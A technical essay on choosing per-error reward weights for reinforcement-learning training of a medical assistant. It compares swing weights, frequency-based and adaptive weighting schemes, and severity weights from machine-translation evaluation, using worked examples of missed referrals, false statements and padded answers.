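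The experiments also suggest that the figure of 125 is likely to be too high. When people adjust too little for range, their ratings partly reflect general importance instead. The clinician will probably rate the referral swing too high, because it covers only two errors, and the padding swing too low, because it covers 50. Both mistakes make a missed referral look worse relative to a padded answer than the clinician believes it is.

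A developer can test for this by splitting a swing. If the clinician gives a rating of 20 to reducing padded answers from 60 to 10, then the ratings for reducing them from 60 to 35 and from 35 to 10 should add up to 20. Ratings of 18 for each half would suggest that the clinician is rating padding in general and paying little attention to the amount. Ratings of 15 and 5 would be consistent, but they would mean that each padded answer does more harm when padding is common, so a single per-error weight would be only an approximation.

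### The swing weight matrix

Parnell and Trainor, who taught systems engineering at West Point, saw the same problem in their students. The students said they understood swing weights but went back to weighting by importance when a criterion was familiar. One colleague said about variation in general, "You explain it, they seem to get it, and they forget."

Their remedy is the *swing weight matrix*, a table that separates importance from variation. The columns stand for high, medium and low importance, and the rows for large, medium and small variation between the best and worst levels. Stakeholders place each criterion in a cell before assigning weights. A criterion must have a higher weight than any other that is lower on one dimension and no higher on the other. Criteria in the cell for high importance and large variation must therefore have the highest weights.

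The US Army used the matrix for its 2005 review of base closures, which compared about 100 installations on 40 criteria. Three experienced analysts spent several hours defining "importance" and settled on how hard it would be for the Army to change a feature of a base. Land for large tank exercises got the maximum weight of 100, because the Army could hardly buy more of it. Facilities for practising urban combat got 10. A senior official objected that such training was vital to the war on terrorism, but accepted the weight after hearing that the Army could build those facilities elsewhere. The analysts filled in the matrix before they had the data. They later moved some criteria to other rows because the variation was larger or smaller than expected, but left every criterion in its column.

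The matrix makes it easier to explain a weight and to see what would change it. It is less useful for choosing the numbers in the medical example. Missed referrals have high importance and small variation, padding has low importance and large variation, and false statements are in the middle on both. The consistency rules don't rank any of these three cells above another, so the clinician still has to compare the swings.

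### Monat's case for fixed scales

The ranges so far have been *local scales*, which run from the worst to the best of the options being considered. Monat argues that these scales cause the trouble, because people have stable ideas of what counts as a good or bad price and are reluctant to change their weights just because the options are close together. Monat therefore proposes combining ordinary importance weights with *global scales*, whose endpoints come from the decision maker's experience or imagination.

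The argument starts with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0. The cheapest car wins easily, although it is only $200 cheaper than the most expensive and is the worst, or equal worst, on everything else. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights for the range only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights. On a global scale, where $20,000 scores 0 and $12,000 scores 10, all three prices score about 5, and the most expensive car wins comfortably because of its fuel economy, performance and style.

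Monat then tested both methods on similar choices. In the first experiment, 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute considered three cars whose prices were within 1% of each other. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's scores ranked the cars in the same order, with the car that had the best features apart from price first. With local scales and swing weights, one person's scores put a different car first, and six people's scores put the third car above the second. An experiment with televisions gave a similar result, while one with guitars found no real difference. Among people whose car rankings differed between the two methods, the median swing weight on price was 0.33, compared with 0.11 among the rest. Those people had apparently given price its usual importance, although the cars' prices differed by only $200.

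This is good evidence that swing weights can fail in practice, but weaker evidence for using global scales instead. Monat deliberately chose cases in which a heavily weighted criterion has a tiny range, where local scales are most likely to fail, and did not look for cases where global scales would fail. The standard of correctness is also questionable, because a buyer could reasonably prefer the third car, which was $100 cheaper than the second but got one less mile per gallon and scored one point lower for style.

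The main objection is that importance weights still depend on the range even when the scale is global. Participants chose their own endpoints, and their worst prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000 and their best from $10,000 to $22,000. They rated importance after being told to disregard the data, so nothing tied the ratings to the endpoints. For a given weight, a difference of $1,000 counts about a quarter as much on a scale from $10,000 to $60,000 as on one from $18,000 to $31,000. Monat suggests that people subconsciously have the right range in mind when they rate importance, but concedes that this needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, had already found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people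 for global endpoints. Morton and Fasolo mention a related claim, that importance and swing weights nearly coincide on scales running from "neutral" to "good", but know of no direct test of it.

The obvious compromise is to put swing weights on a global scale, as several other analysts have done. This doesn't correct for the range twice, though Monat worries that it would, because the score gives an option's position on the scale and the swing weight gives the value of the whole scale. In the medical example, the developer could use fixed ranges of 0 to 20 missed referrals, 0 to 40 false statements and 0 to 100 padded answers. A clinician with the same values as before would rate the swings at 100, 40 and 4. Dividing by the ranges gives weights per error of 5, 1 and 0.04, which is again a ratio of 125 : 25 : 1.

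### Ranges that move during training

The ranges on which the clinician based the ratings change as the model trains, whereas a family choosing a car compares the same cars throughout. Partway through training, the assistant might be down to 1 missed referral, 6 false statements and 20 padded answers per 100. If the best attainable levels are still 0, 4 and 10, the remaining swings are 1, 2 and 10.

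| | At the start | Partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 2, 6, 50 | 1, 2, 10 |
| Ratings that fit the clinician's values | 100, 60, 20 | 100, 40, 8 |
| Resulting per-error ratio | 125 : 25 : 1 | 125 : 25 : 1 |
| Per-error ratio if the old ratings stay | 125 : 25 : 1 | 50 : 15 : 1 |

If value is linear, so that each further error of a type does the same harm, the exchange rate between individual errors should stay fixed, and the swing weights must change whenever the ranges do. If the developer rescales the scores to the new ranges but keeps the old ratings, a missed referral goes from counting as much as 125 padded answers to counting as much as 50, even though the clinicians' judgments haven't changed. Software that automatically rescales each score to the best and worst values in the latest batch can cause this shift at every step.

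Otway and Edwards (1977), in *Application of a Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique*, had to adjust weights that were set over wider ranges than the options covered. Ten specialists in nuclear waste weighted seven criteria for disposal sites before there were any sites to compare, so the ranges had to be wide. One range for earthquake risk went up to a yearly probability of 1, and the researchers later admitted that nobody would seriously propose such a site. One of the specialists then invented six sites, whose underground distances from the public covered only 22.5% of the range for that criterion. Otway and Edwards multiplied each weight by the share of its range that the sites covered, then normalized the results. When the sites were rescored on the narrower ranges, these adjusted weights gave the same ranking as the original scales. Using the old weights with the new scores reversed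 the order of two pairs of sites, though the best site stayed the same.

They also advised asking the specialists whether they were satisfied with the recalculated ratios. For a reward function, the developer would keep using the per-error weights during training and would recalculate the swing weights only to show clinicians what those weights imply for the remaining errors. A clinician who sees 100, 40 and 8 and finds the 8 absurdly low gives the developer useful information.

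The UK government's advice about car safety needs care when applied to training. If the assistant stops missing referrals altogether, the swing is zero and so is the swing weight. A zero weight is correct for choosing among finished models that are all equally safe. During training, however, the penalty also discourages the model from starting to miss referrals again. If the developer removes it, a model that learns to save words by leaving out the advice to go to hospital would not be penalized. The per-error weight should therefore stay at 50 even when the current count is zero.

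The developer should ask for new ratings when there is reason to doubt that value is linear over the levels the model has reached. The clinician considered only 0 to 2 missed referrals per 100 answers, so multiplying 50 by 42 would be a guess. With 42 missed referrals, a hospital might withdraw the assistant entirely. Amos Tversky suggested to Otway and Edwards that people should judge a fixed interval, smaller than the full range but large enough for the difference to matter to them. A fixed interval lets the developer repeat the same question during training, although Otway and Edwards noted that nobody had tested whether people could properly take such limits into account.

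The developer also needs new ratings when the errors themselves have changed. Training may remove the obvious false statements first and leave the plausible ones, which patients are more likely to act on. The count falls from 10 to 4, but each of the 4 may do more harm than the average of the original 10. The count doesn't measure the harm per statement, so the developer has to show clinicians a fresh sample of the false statements and ask again how many padded answers are as bad as one of them.

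## Weighting by frequency

Weights based on frequency are the easiest to obtain, because a developer only has to count errors. But there are different ways to count them. A developer can measure the share of real conversations that contain an error, such as a missed emergency referral. The rate can also be measured in training samples, where it depends partly on which prompts the developer chose. A third option is to count errors within one answer, such as three false sentences out of ten.

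How often an error occurs in use depends on which questions users ask and how much a model's answers to the same question vary, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Many queries that looked safe after one sample eventually produced a harmful answer when the researchers kept sampling.

### Counting frequency twice

Let pₖ be the average number of errors of type k per answer in the training samples. Training raises the average reward, which is

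E[R] = −Σ wₖpₖ

A common error already has more influence than a rare one with the same weight, because it lowers the reward more often. If the developer also makes each weight proportional to the error's frequency, so that wₖ = c·pₖ, frequency counts twice, and the average reward at the start of training is −cΣpₖ².

Weighting each type of error by its count per 100 answers would give the medical assistant's missed referrals a weight of 2, its false statements 10 and its padding 60. One padded answer would then count as much as 30 missed referrals, and padding would make up 97% of the total penalty.

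The mistake is harder to notice when the developer starts from sensible weights. Multiplying the clinician's per-error weights of 50, 10 and 0.4 by the error counts gives 100 penalty points for missed referrals, 100 for false statements and 24 for padding. These totals help the developer decide which error to work on first. But if the developer copies them into the reward as per-error weights, a missed referral counts as much as 4.2 padded answers, instead of 125 under the clinician's weights.

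Dividing by frequency to balance the errors also involves an assumption about harm. It gives every error type the same total penalty at the start, which assumes that all the missed referrals together do exactly as much harm as all the padding.

### When frequency does affect the right weight

The derivation uses the error rates in training, but the developer cares about the rates in use. Suppose emergencies are ten times as common, relative to other questions, in the training prompts as in real conversations. Some patients have symptoms that could come from either heartburn or a heart attack. If the penalty is 50 points for a missed referral and 1 point for a needless trip to hospital, the model should refer these patients whenever the odds of an emergency are higher than 1 to 50. But in training, the odds of an emergency given these symptoms are ten times as high, so the model learns to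 refer patients whenever the real odds are higher than 1 to 500. The extra emergencies have the same effect as multiplying the penalty for missed referrals by ten.

If the mix of prompts in training differs from real use, the developer can correct for this by multiplying each prompt's contribution to the update by its share of real use divided by its share of training. This factor depends on the prompt rather than the type of error, because the same type of error can occur on different kinds of prompts, such as padding in an answer about an emergency. In GRPO, the developer has to apply the factor to the advantage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it if it were applied to all the group's rewards.

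*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes an extreme mismatch in which training used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising and the answers became much shorter, so the researchers added harmless prompts, including some that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

The other exception is harm that isn't proportional to the number of errors. If H(p) is the total harm at error rate p, the right weight is the slope of H at the current rate. If harm grows with the square of the rate, the slope is proportional to p, so the weight should be proportional to frequency. Halving the rate would then remove three quarters of the harm. This is conceivable for padding, if people stop reading the assistant's answers once they expect most of them to be padded. It is much less plausible for missed referrals, because each one mainly harms a different patient.

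### Counting by sentence or by answer

Suppose answer A has 4 sentences, 1 of them false, and answer B has 20 sentences, 2 of them false. The better answer depends on how the developer counts:

| What the penalty counts | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each false sentence | 1 | 2 | A |
| Share of sentences that are false | 0.25 | 0.10 | B |
| Whether the answer has any false sentence | 1 | 1 | Tie |

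Each rule also gives the model a different incentive. If the penalty depends on the number of false sentences, the model can lower it by writing less. If it depends on the share of sentences that are false, the model can lower it by adding safe background. If the penalty is the same for one false sentence or several, the model has no incentive to avoid a second one.

A developer who counts errors should count them in the unit that matches the harm. For false statements, that unit is usually the individual claim, because a patient can act on each false claim separately.

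The effect of an error on the total also depends on the size of the segments in which errors are counted. With the standard weights of Wu and colleagues, a false sentence lowers the total by 1.0 and an irrelevant sub-sentence lowers it by 0.6. An irrelevant sentence with two commas contains three sub-sentences, so it lowers the total by 1.8, almost twice as much as a false sentence. Without the commas, it would lower the total by only 0.6.

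A separate experiment on toxic language avoided this problem by using a classifier to score the text after every sentence. If Tⱼ is the toxicity of the text up to sentence j, the reward for that sentence is Tⱼ₋₁ − Tⱼ. Adding up the rewards cancels every score except the first and last, so the total depends on the toxicity of the whole text and not on the number of sentences. The model still learns which sentence made the text more toxic. Average toxicity, measured on the worst of four outputs per prompt, was 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the model received one score at the end. However, the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about long answers.

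### Errors too rare to appear in training

An error's frequency shouldn't set its weight, but it limits how much the model can learn from that weight. If an error occurs in 2% of answers and the developer samples 8 answers per prompt, the chance that at least one of them contains the error is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%. When none of them contains the error, the answers don't differ on it, so its weight has no effect.

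*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes the case where rewards are either 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and the group then produces no update. This happened in 44% of groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight gives on average 54% of the update that a very large group would, and reaching 95% takes 69 answers. The formulas are symmetric in success and failure, so the same figures hold for an error that occurs 5% of the time.

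Raising the weight on a rare error doesn't make the error appear more often. In 1,000 answers with an error rate of 0.1%, we expect one error, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Multiplying the weight by ten multiplies both the penalty for each error and the random variation in the total penalty by ten. It also makes one missed referral count as much as 1,250 padded answers.

Sampling more prompts that provoke the error works better. Suppose 10% of prompts describe emergencies and the assistant misses the referral in 20% of its answers to them, for an overall rate of 2%. About 83% of the groups for emergency prompts then contain a missed referral and none of the others do, so 8.3% of all groups contain one. If every prompt carried the same risk, 15% would. If the developer raises the share of emergency prompts to 50%, 42% of groups contain the error.

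To keep the original balance, the developer can multiply the advantages for emergency prompts by 0.2 and those for other prompts by 1.8. The expected update stays the same, but the part that corrects missed referrals is estimated from five times as many examples. The correction matters most when the model can't reliably tell emergencies from other questions, as with the ambiguous symptoms. When the model can tell them apart, the best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the mix, and the developer may prefer to skip the correction and learn faster from the emergencies.

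Some training systems instead discard groups with identical rewards and sample new prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes this because the developer still pays for generating the discarded answers. Discarding can also change the mix of prompts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of groups with identical rewards differs greatly between tasks, and describes an earlier method, MT-GRPO, whose sampler is designed to preserve the intended mix.

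Before choosing any of these methods, the developer needs to know how rare the error is. *Importance sampling* estimates this by drawing answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the substitute. The estimate is right on average, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the ratios can become extremely large if the substitute seldom produces the failures typical of the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the error.

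### Weights that follow the model's failures

Models learn some criteria much faster than others. With fixed weights, a criterion the model has nearly mastered still counts as much as it did at the start of training, so several recent methods shift weight during training toward criteria the model still fails.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, start from four severity classes, with base weights of 4 for nice-to-have criteria, 5 for should-have, 6 for must-have and 8 for contraindications. They divide the criteria into groups and adjust each group's weight after every stage of training:

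τ ← τ + 0.1 × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

weight = base weight × exp(τ)

If a group fails 60% of the time when the average is 30%, its weight rises by about 3%. No weight can go more than 20% above its base or about 17% below it, and another rule keeps the severity classes in order.

MetaRubric scored higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons on medical benchmarks. But it also rewrites unclear criteria and checks answers for evidence, so the gains can't all be attributed to the weights. When Fan and Yoon froze both the weights and the wording, scores fell by 3.17 points on one benchmark and 4.40 on another. The weights mattered more than the wording on only one of these two benchmarks. Each result comes from a single training run.

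Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, use a stronger adjustment. For each criterion they estimate P, the degree to which the model's better answers already satisfy it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new weight is

weight = base weight × (1 − P + ε)^γ

where ε is a small constant and γ is 2 in the main experiments. They then rescale the weights to keep their total the same. With equal base weights, a criterion at P = 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one at P = 0.9. The better of two versions of Focal Reward outperformed the strongest fixed-weight method in all 18 comparisons, and the average gain was between 1.38 and 2.50 points depending on the model.

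*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes each weight proportional to the score's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), on the reasoning that once nearly all answers score well, the remaining differences are mostly noise. In tool-calling tests, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% with a small model, but only from 36.27% to 36.35% with a larger one. He and colleagues tested it with only two rewards at a time.

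*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets weights using each objective's gradient, which is the parameter change that would improve that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that helps the others. On mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, with most of the difference going to accuracy. Even so, answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 for fixed weights that favoured accuracy, and accuracy was the same at 0.836. However, the method slows training. In tests by He and colleagues, it made each training step 159% to 189% longer, while SAW added less than 3%.

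None of these methods can help with a criterion that every sampled answer fails. *CompoWorld* (2026), which also gives more weight to unmet criteria, notes that the learning signal is then zero.

### Whether the goal stays the same

One defense of adaptive weights is that they help the optimization without changing the goal. Two experiments support this. Huang and colleagues got an average score of 48.62 on four benchmarks when they kept adjusting the weights throughout training, compared with 46.04 when they kept the first set of adjusted weights and 46.15 with equal weights. Fan and Yoon retrained a model from the start on the final version of their rubric, and it scored 9.04 on a hard set of medical conversations, compared with 13.02 for their full method and 10.56 for GRPO with the original rubric. The final rubric also included rewritten criteria, so this experiment doesn't isolate the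 effect of the weights. Still, in both cases the benefit seems to come from changing the reward as the model changes rather than from finding better priorities.

However, a weight that depends on the error rate can change what training maximizes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows this for methods that give more weight to hard prompts. If p is the success rate and the method multiplies the gradient of p by f(p), then by the chain rule the result is the gradient of a function F(p) whose derivative is f. Training then maximizes F(p) instead of p.

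If Focal Reward multiplies each error type's penalty by the square of its error rate, training roughly minimizes the sum of the cubed error rates, each multiplied by its base weight. For rare errors, SAW's weight grows with the square root of the error rate, so the total penalty grows with the rate to the power of 1.5. Both methods therefore bring back some of the double counting from weighting by frequency.

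The effect on the medical assistant can be large. The table starts from the clinician's exchange rate and applies each rule to the initial error rates, taking P as the share of answers without the error and ignoring ε. It includes a milder rule, inspired by a method called POW3R, that *RuACT* (2026) uses for comparison. This rule multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass, so the weight rises by at most half.

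| Rule | Padded answers that count the same as one missed referral |
|---|---|
| Clinician's fixed weights | 125 |
| MetaRubric, after one update | 118 |
| POW3R-style rule | 88 |
| MetaRubric, at its limits | 87 |
| SAW | 15 |
| Weights multiplied by frequency | 4.2 |
| Focal Reward | 0.14 |

All the rules reach their best value at zero errors, so if the model could eliminate every error, the differences between them would affect only the path training takes. They affect the final model when reducing one kind of error increases another. Lu and colleagues found such a conflict in two of the models they tried, where shorter answers were less accurate.

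Suppose the assistant can avoid 50 padded answers by missing one more referral. This is a bad trade under the clinician's weights, MetaRubric and the POW3R-style rule. Under Focal Reward, it is a good trade until missed referrals have risen from 2 to about 3.1 per 100 answers and padded answers have fallen from 60 to about 5. By the clinician's weights, that outcome is 33 points worse than the starting point.

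The published results are too coarse to rule out this kind of harm. Huang and colleagues report pass rates for criteria that the untrained model already met well. On general tasks, the rate was 0.3 or 0.4 points lower with Focal Reward than with fixed weights for all three models, though on science tasks it was higher for all three. A drop of 0.4 points is trivial if it means slightly more padding. If it instead came from missed referrals, they would rise from 2 to 2.4 per 100 answers, an increase of a fifth.

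They also started Focal Reward from two different sets of base weights, and the adjusted weights became very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical proportions). They regard this as robustness, but it also means that if a developer chose the base weights to express priorities, those priorities may have little influence. However, the comparison used average weights for five bands of criteria, so it could hide differences between individual criteria.

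The defence is therefore reasonable for MetaRubric, whose limits keep every exchange rate within a factor of 1.44 of its starting value, but weak for Focal Reward. SAW lets the developer multiply its weights by fixed priorities, but the exchange rate in the table falls from 125 to 15 even with those priorities included. A developer who wants the faster learning can limit the adjustments or return to the clinician's weights for the last part of training. In either case, the developer should use the clinician's weights to choose which version of the model to keep.

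## Weighting by severity

The average reward already reflects how often an error occurs, so the per-error weight only has to describe how bad one occurrence is. Developers usually ask annotators, or another model, to label each error as minor, major or critical, and then choose a number for each label. The labels only rank errors by severity, so they don't determine how far apart the numbers should be.

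### How translation researchers arrived at 1 and 5

Researchers in machine translation have a long record of turning labels into numbers. Their main framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), dates from 2014. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, explain how it works. An evaluator marks every error in a translation and records its type, such as an omission or a grammar mistake, and its severity. Each error adds a penalty to the total:

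penalty = severity multiplier × error-type weight

The type weights are all 1 unless the client wants to emphasize one type, such as accuracy in a legal text. The default severity multipliers are 0 for a neutral change, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A minor error has a limited effect on how usable the text is, and a major error has a serious effect. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

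Lommel and colleagues want the multipliers to grow exponentially, to reflect the higher risk and impact at each level. This is a reason to make the steps larger as errors get worse, but it doesn't determine how much larger, since 1, 3, 9 and 1, 10, 100 both grow exponentially.

Some data support the weight of 5 for a major error. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error (the MQM standard recommended 10 at the time). For each weight, they resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of the translation systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell the systems apart.

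They dropped the critical level, because what counts as critical often depends on context and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective for annotators. They also made two exceptions to the weights of 1 and 5. A minor punctuation error got 0.1, since software can easily correct it and it doesn't change the meaning. Punctuation made up a fifth of the errors in the English–German translations but only 1.6% of the machine systems' total penalty. If minor punctuation errors had a weight of 1, that share would have been about 13%. A passage too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors got 25, the same as five major errors, which was the most annotators could otherwise mark in a passage. The MQM defaults also use 25, but for a single critical error.

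This is a sensible way to rank translation systems, but it doesn't measure harm, because a weight can give a stable ranking even if readers would disagree with the weight. The ranking also gave little information about how many minor errors should equal one major error, since counting only the major errors put the systems in almost the same order.

*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) applied a similar test to the critical level. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, rankings from random subsets of the data had an average correlation of 0.27. Raising the critical weight from 10 to 25 lowered the correlation to 0.05. Even 0.27 is low, and repeatability is again a poor guide to how much worse a critical error is than other errors.

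*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for the weight of 5. Annotators marked minor and major errors in German translations, then gave each passage an overall score from 0 to 100. The weights that best matched those scores counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

The closeness to 5 is less impressive because every annotator had to complete a tutorial that taught a similar ratio. They were told to give 80% to a sentence with one minor error, and 20% or 5% to sentences with one major error. Those scores are 20, 80 and 95 points below perfect, so a major error lost 4 to 4.75 times as many points as a minor one.

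### Current practice

*LQM* (2026) still uses the old weights of 1, 5 and 25, with 25 for a critical error. It divides the total penalty by the number of words and subtracts the result from a perfect score, with a minimum of zero. One critical error therefore reduces the score of any translation of up to 25 words to 0, but lowers the score of a 500-word translation by only 5 points out of 100.

Automatic metrics also use these weights. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, had a language model find and label the errors, then applied penalties of roughly 5 and 1 for major and minor errors. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a Google model trained partly on MQM totals to predict quality scores. A developer who uses such a model as a reward also adopts the five-to-one ratio, even though Freitag and colleagues chose it for ranking systems.

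Many evaluators now let annotators weigh the errors themselves. Kocmi and colleagues recommend using the annotator's overall score instead of a formula. Annotators used this method for 14 of 16 language pairs at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) keeps the minor and major labels and adds a score in steps of 5%, with a description of what each score range means.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses finer labels, with five severity levels. Level 1 is for errors so slight that some translators wouldn't call them errors. To compare these labels with older data, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) leaves out level 1, counts levels 2 and 3 as minor, and counts levels 4 and 5 as major, so the extra detail has no effect on the weights.

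### Severity weights as a training signal

Weights that work for evaluation may work badly for training. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained an English-to-French translation model with PPO. Another model, xCOMET, marked the errors in each translation and labelled their severity. Each token got a reward based on its label, and the researchers compared five sets of rewards. The last column gives the results on COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

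| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Loss compared with a correct token | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2, 2, 2 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 1, 5, 25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20, 24, 25 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4, 6, 7 | 87.17 |
| Reversed version of their own | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 1, 3, 7 | 85.90 |

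Ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, scored 86.01, so the standard MQM weights gave no improvement on this measure. The researchers' own weights raised the score by 1.16 points. In their set, a critical error counts only 1.75 times as much as a minor one, compared with 25 times under MQM.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to gradual steps between the rewards, since abrupt changes can make training unstable. This may explain why their set did better than the MQM weights, but not why it did better than its reversed version, which has the same steps of 4, 2 and 1 in the opposite order. Their set also gives a positive reward for every token, even in a critical error, so the model gains by writing more, while the reversed version penalizes even correct tokens, so the model gains by stopping early. The experiment can't separate the effect of these length incentives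 from the effect of the severity weights.

The results also don't show that critical errors are only slightly worse than minor ones. COMET22 measures average quality, and a model can improve its average while making as many critical errors as before. chrF, a character-based measure, fell from 67.6 to about 60 with all five sets.

The reward applies to every token, so an error's penalty also depends on its length. With the researchers' weights, a four-token minor error loses 16 points, while a one-token critical error loses 7. This would be dangerous in medicine, where one wrong digit in a dosage can be the worst error in the answer. A developer can avoid the problem by applying one penalty to the whole error.

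Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, did treat each error as a unit. They fine-tuned translation models on text that professional translators had already annotated. If p is the probability that the model would produce a marked error, the training loss for that error is

−w × log(1 − p)

where w is 0.1 for minor punctuation, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. They also used 5 for garbled passages instead of the usual 25. For English to German, an automatic error score fell from 4.20 to 2.94, compared with 3.57 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations. However, adding the weighted penalty lowered the score by only 0.16. The rest came from training on the translations, leaving the errors out of the text to imitate, and ignoring whatever followed the first error. They didn't try other severity weights, so the result supports using annotated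 errors but says little about the ratio of 5.

### Who chose the numbers in medical rubrics

OpenAI had 262 physicians write the criteria for HealthBench and assign each one points based on how important they judged it to be. The criteria belong to particular conversations, so a physician could heavily penalize the omission of emergency advice for a patient with chest pain and ignore it for one with a mild rash. These are importance ratings, but each criterion is either met or not met, so the physician is in effect rating a single failure, which avoids much of the trouble with ranges. However, 8 points from one physician may not mean as much harm as 8 points from another.

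The hand-set category weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* and the base weights in the more recent *MetaRubric* are plausible settings for an experiment, but they are not measurements of harm.

These schemes also differ greatly in how much worse the most severe failure can be than the mildest:

| Scheme | Mildest | Most severe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best set in Ramos and colleagues | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
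| *MetaRubric* | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| MQM defaults | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Clinician's weights for the medical assistant | 0.4 | 50 | 125 |

Raters using a scale of 1 to 10 can't mark one error as more than ten times as bad as another. If a missed referral gets the maximum of 10 points and a padded answer gets 1, ten padded answers count the same as one missed referral. Physicians who believe the true figure is 125 can't record that, so developers won't see it in the scores. Developers should therefore be wary of using benchmark points directly as penalties. If they collect their own ratings, they can allow fractions below 1 or leave the top of the scale open.

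### Deriving a weight from expected loss

Instead of choosing a number for a label, a developer can estimate what the error leads to. The weight of an error is then its expected loss, which is the sum over the possible outcomes of

extra probability of the outcome because of the error × loss if it happens

Suppose one missed referral in 50 leads to a lasting injury, and one false statement in 250 leads to the same injury. A missed referral then needs five times the weight of a false statement, which matches the clinician's ratio. If the second figure is one in 500 instead, the ratio is 10. These probabilities are often hard to estimate because they depend on whether patients follow the advice and whether someone else catches the mistake. But developers can investigate them, for example by following up a sample of conversations or asking emergency doctors what usually happens after a delay.

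The other factor is the size of the loss. Health economists measure this with a *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. Multiplying the weight by the duration gives the healthy time lost. If the injury has a weight of 0.2 and lasts a year, the patient loses 73 days of healthy life. A missed referral that causes the injury one time in 50 has an expected loss of about 1.5 days.

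*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) estimated disability weights for 220 conditions from surveys of more than 30,000 people. Each question described two people with different health problems, and respondents said which one was healthier, which is much easier than giving a condition a number. The researchers recovered distances between conditions from these answers by assuming that people disagree more often when two conditions are close in severity. In the simplest version of such a model, two conditions are one unit apart if 84% of people consider the first worse than the second, and about two units apart if 98% do.

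These comparisons don't show where zero is, so the researchers also asked some participants which of two health programmes does more good, such as one that prevents deaths or one that prevents a number of cases of a disease. They used the answers to set the ends of the scale at full health and death. The resulting weights ranged from below 0.05 for about a quarter of the conditions to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. Each survey's results correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

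A developer could use the same design for model errors by showing clinicians two faulty answers and asking which is worse. The method has trouble when the errors differ greatly in severity. If every clinician says that a missed referral is worse than padding, the comparison doesn't show whether it is 10 or 1,000 times worse. The developer needs to include errors of intermediate severity, so that clinicians disagree somewhat about neighbouring pairs. The developer also needs a few questions of another kind to set the scale's zero point. These questions matter most for padding, because disability weights don't cover the annoyance of reading an unnecessary paragraph.

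### Asking for a point of indifference

The most direct question is how many padded answers are as bad as one missed referral. Unlike a swing weight, the answer is already an exchange rate between single errors, so the developer doesn't have to convert it from a range. Few people can name a figure like 125 outright, but a clinician who would accept 50 more padded answers to prevent one missed referral, but not 500, has placed it between those numbers, and further questions can narrow it. The developer can also compare both errors with a third. If one missed referral is as bad as 5 false statements and one false statement is as bad as 25 padded answers, the direct answer should be near 125.

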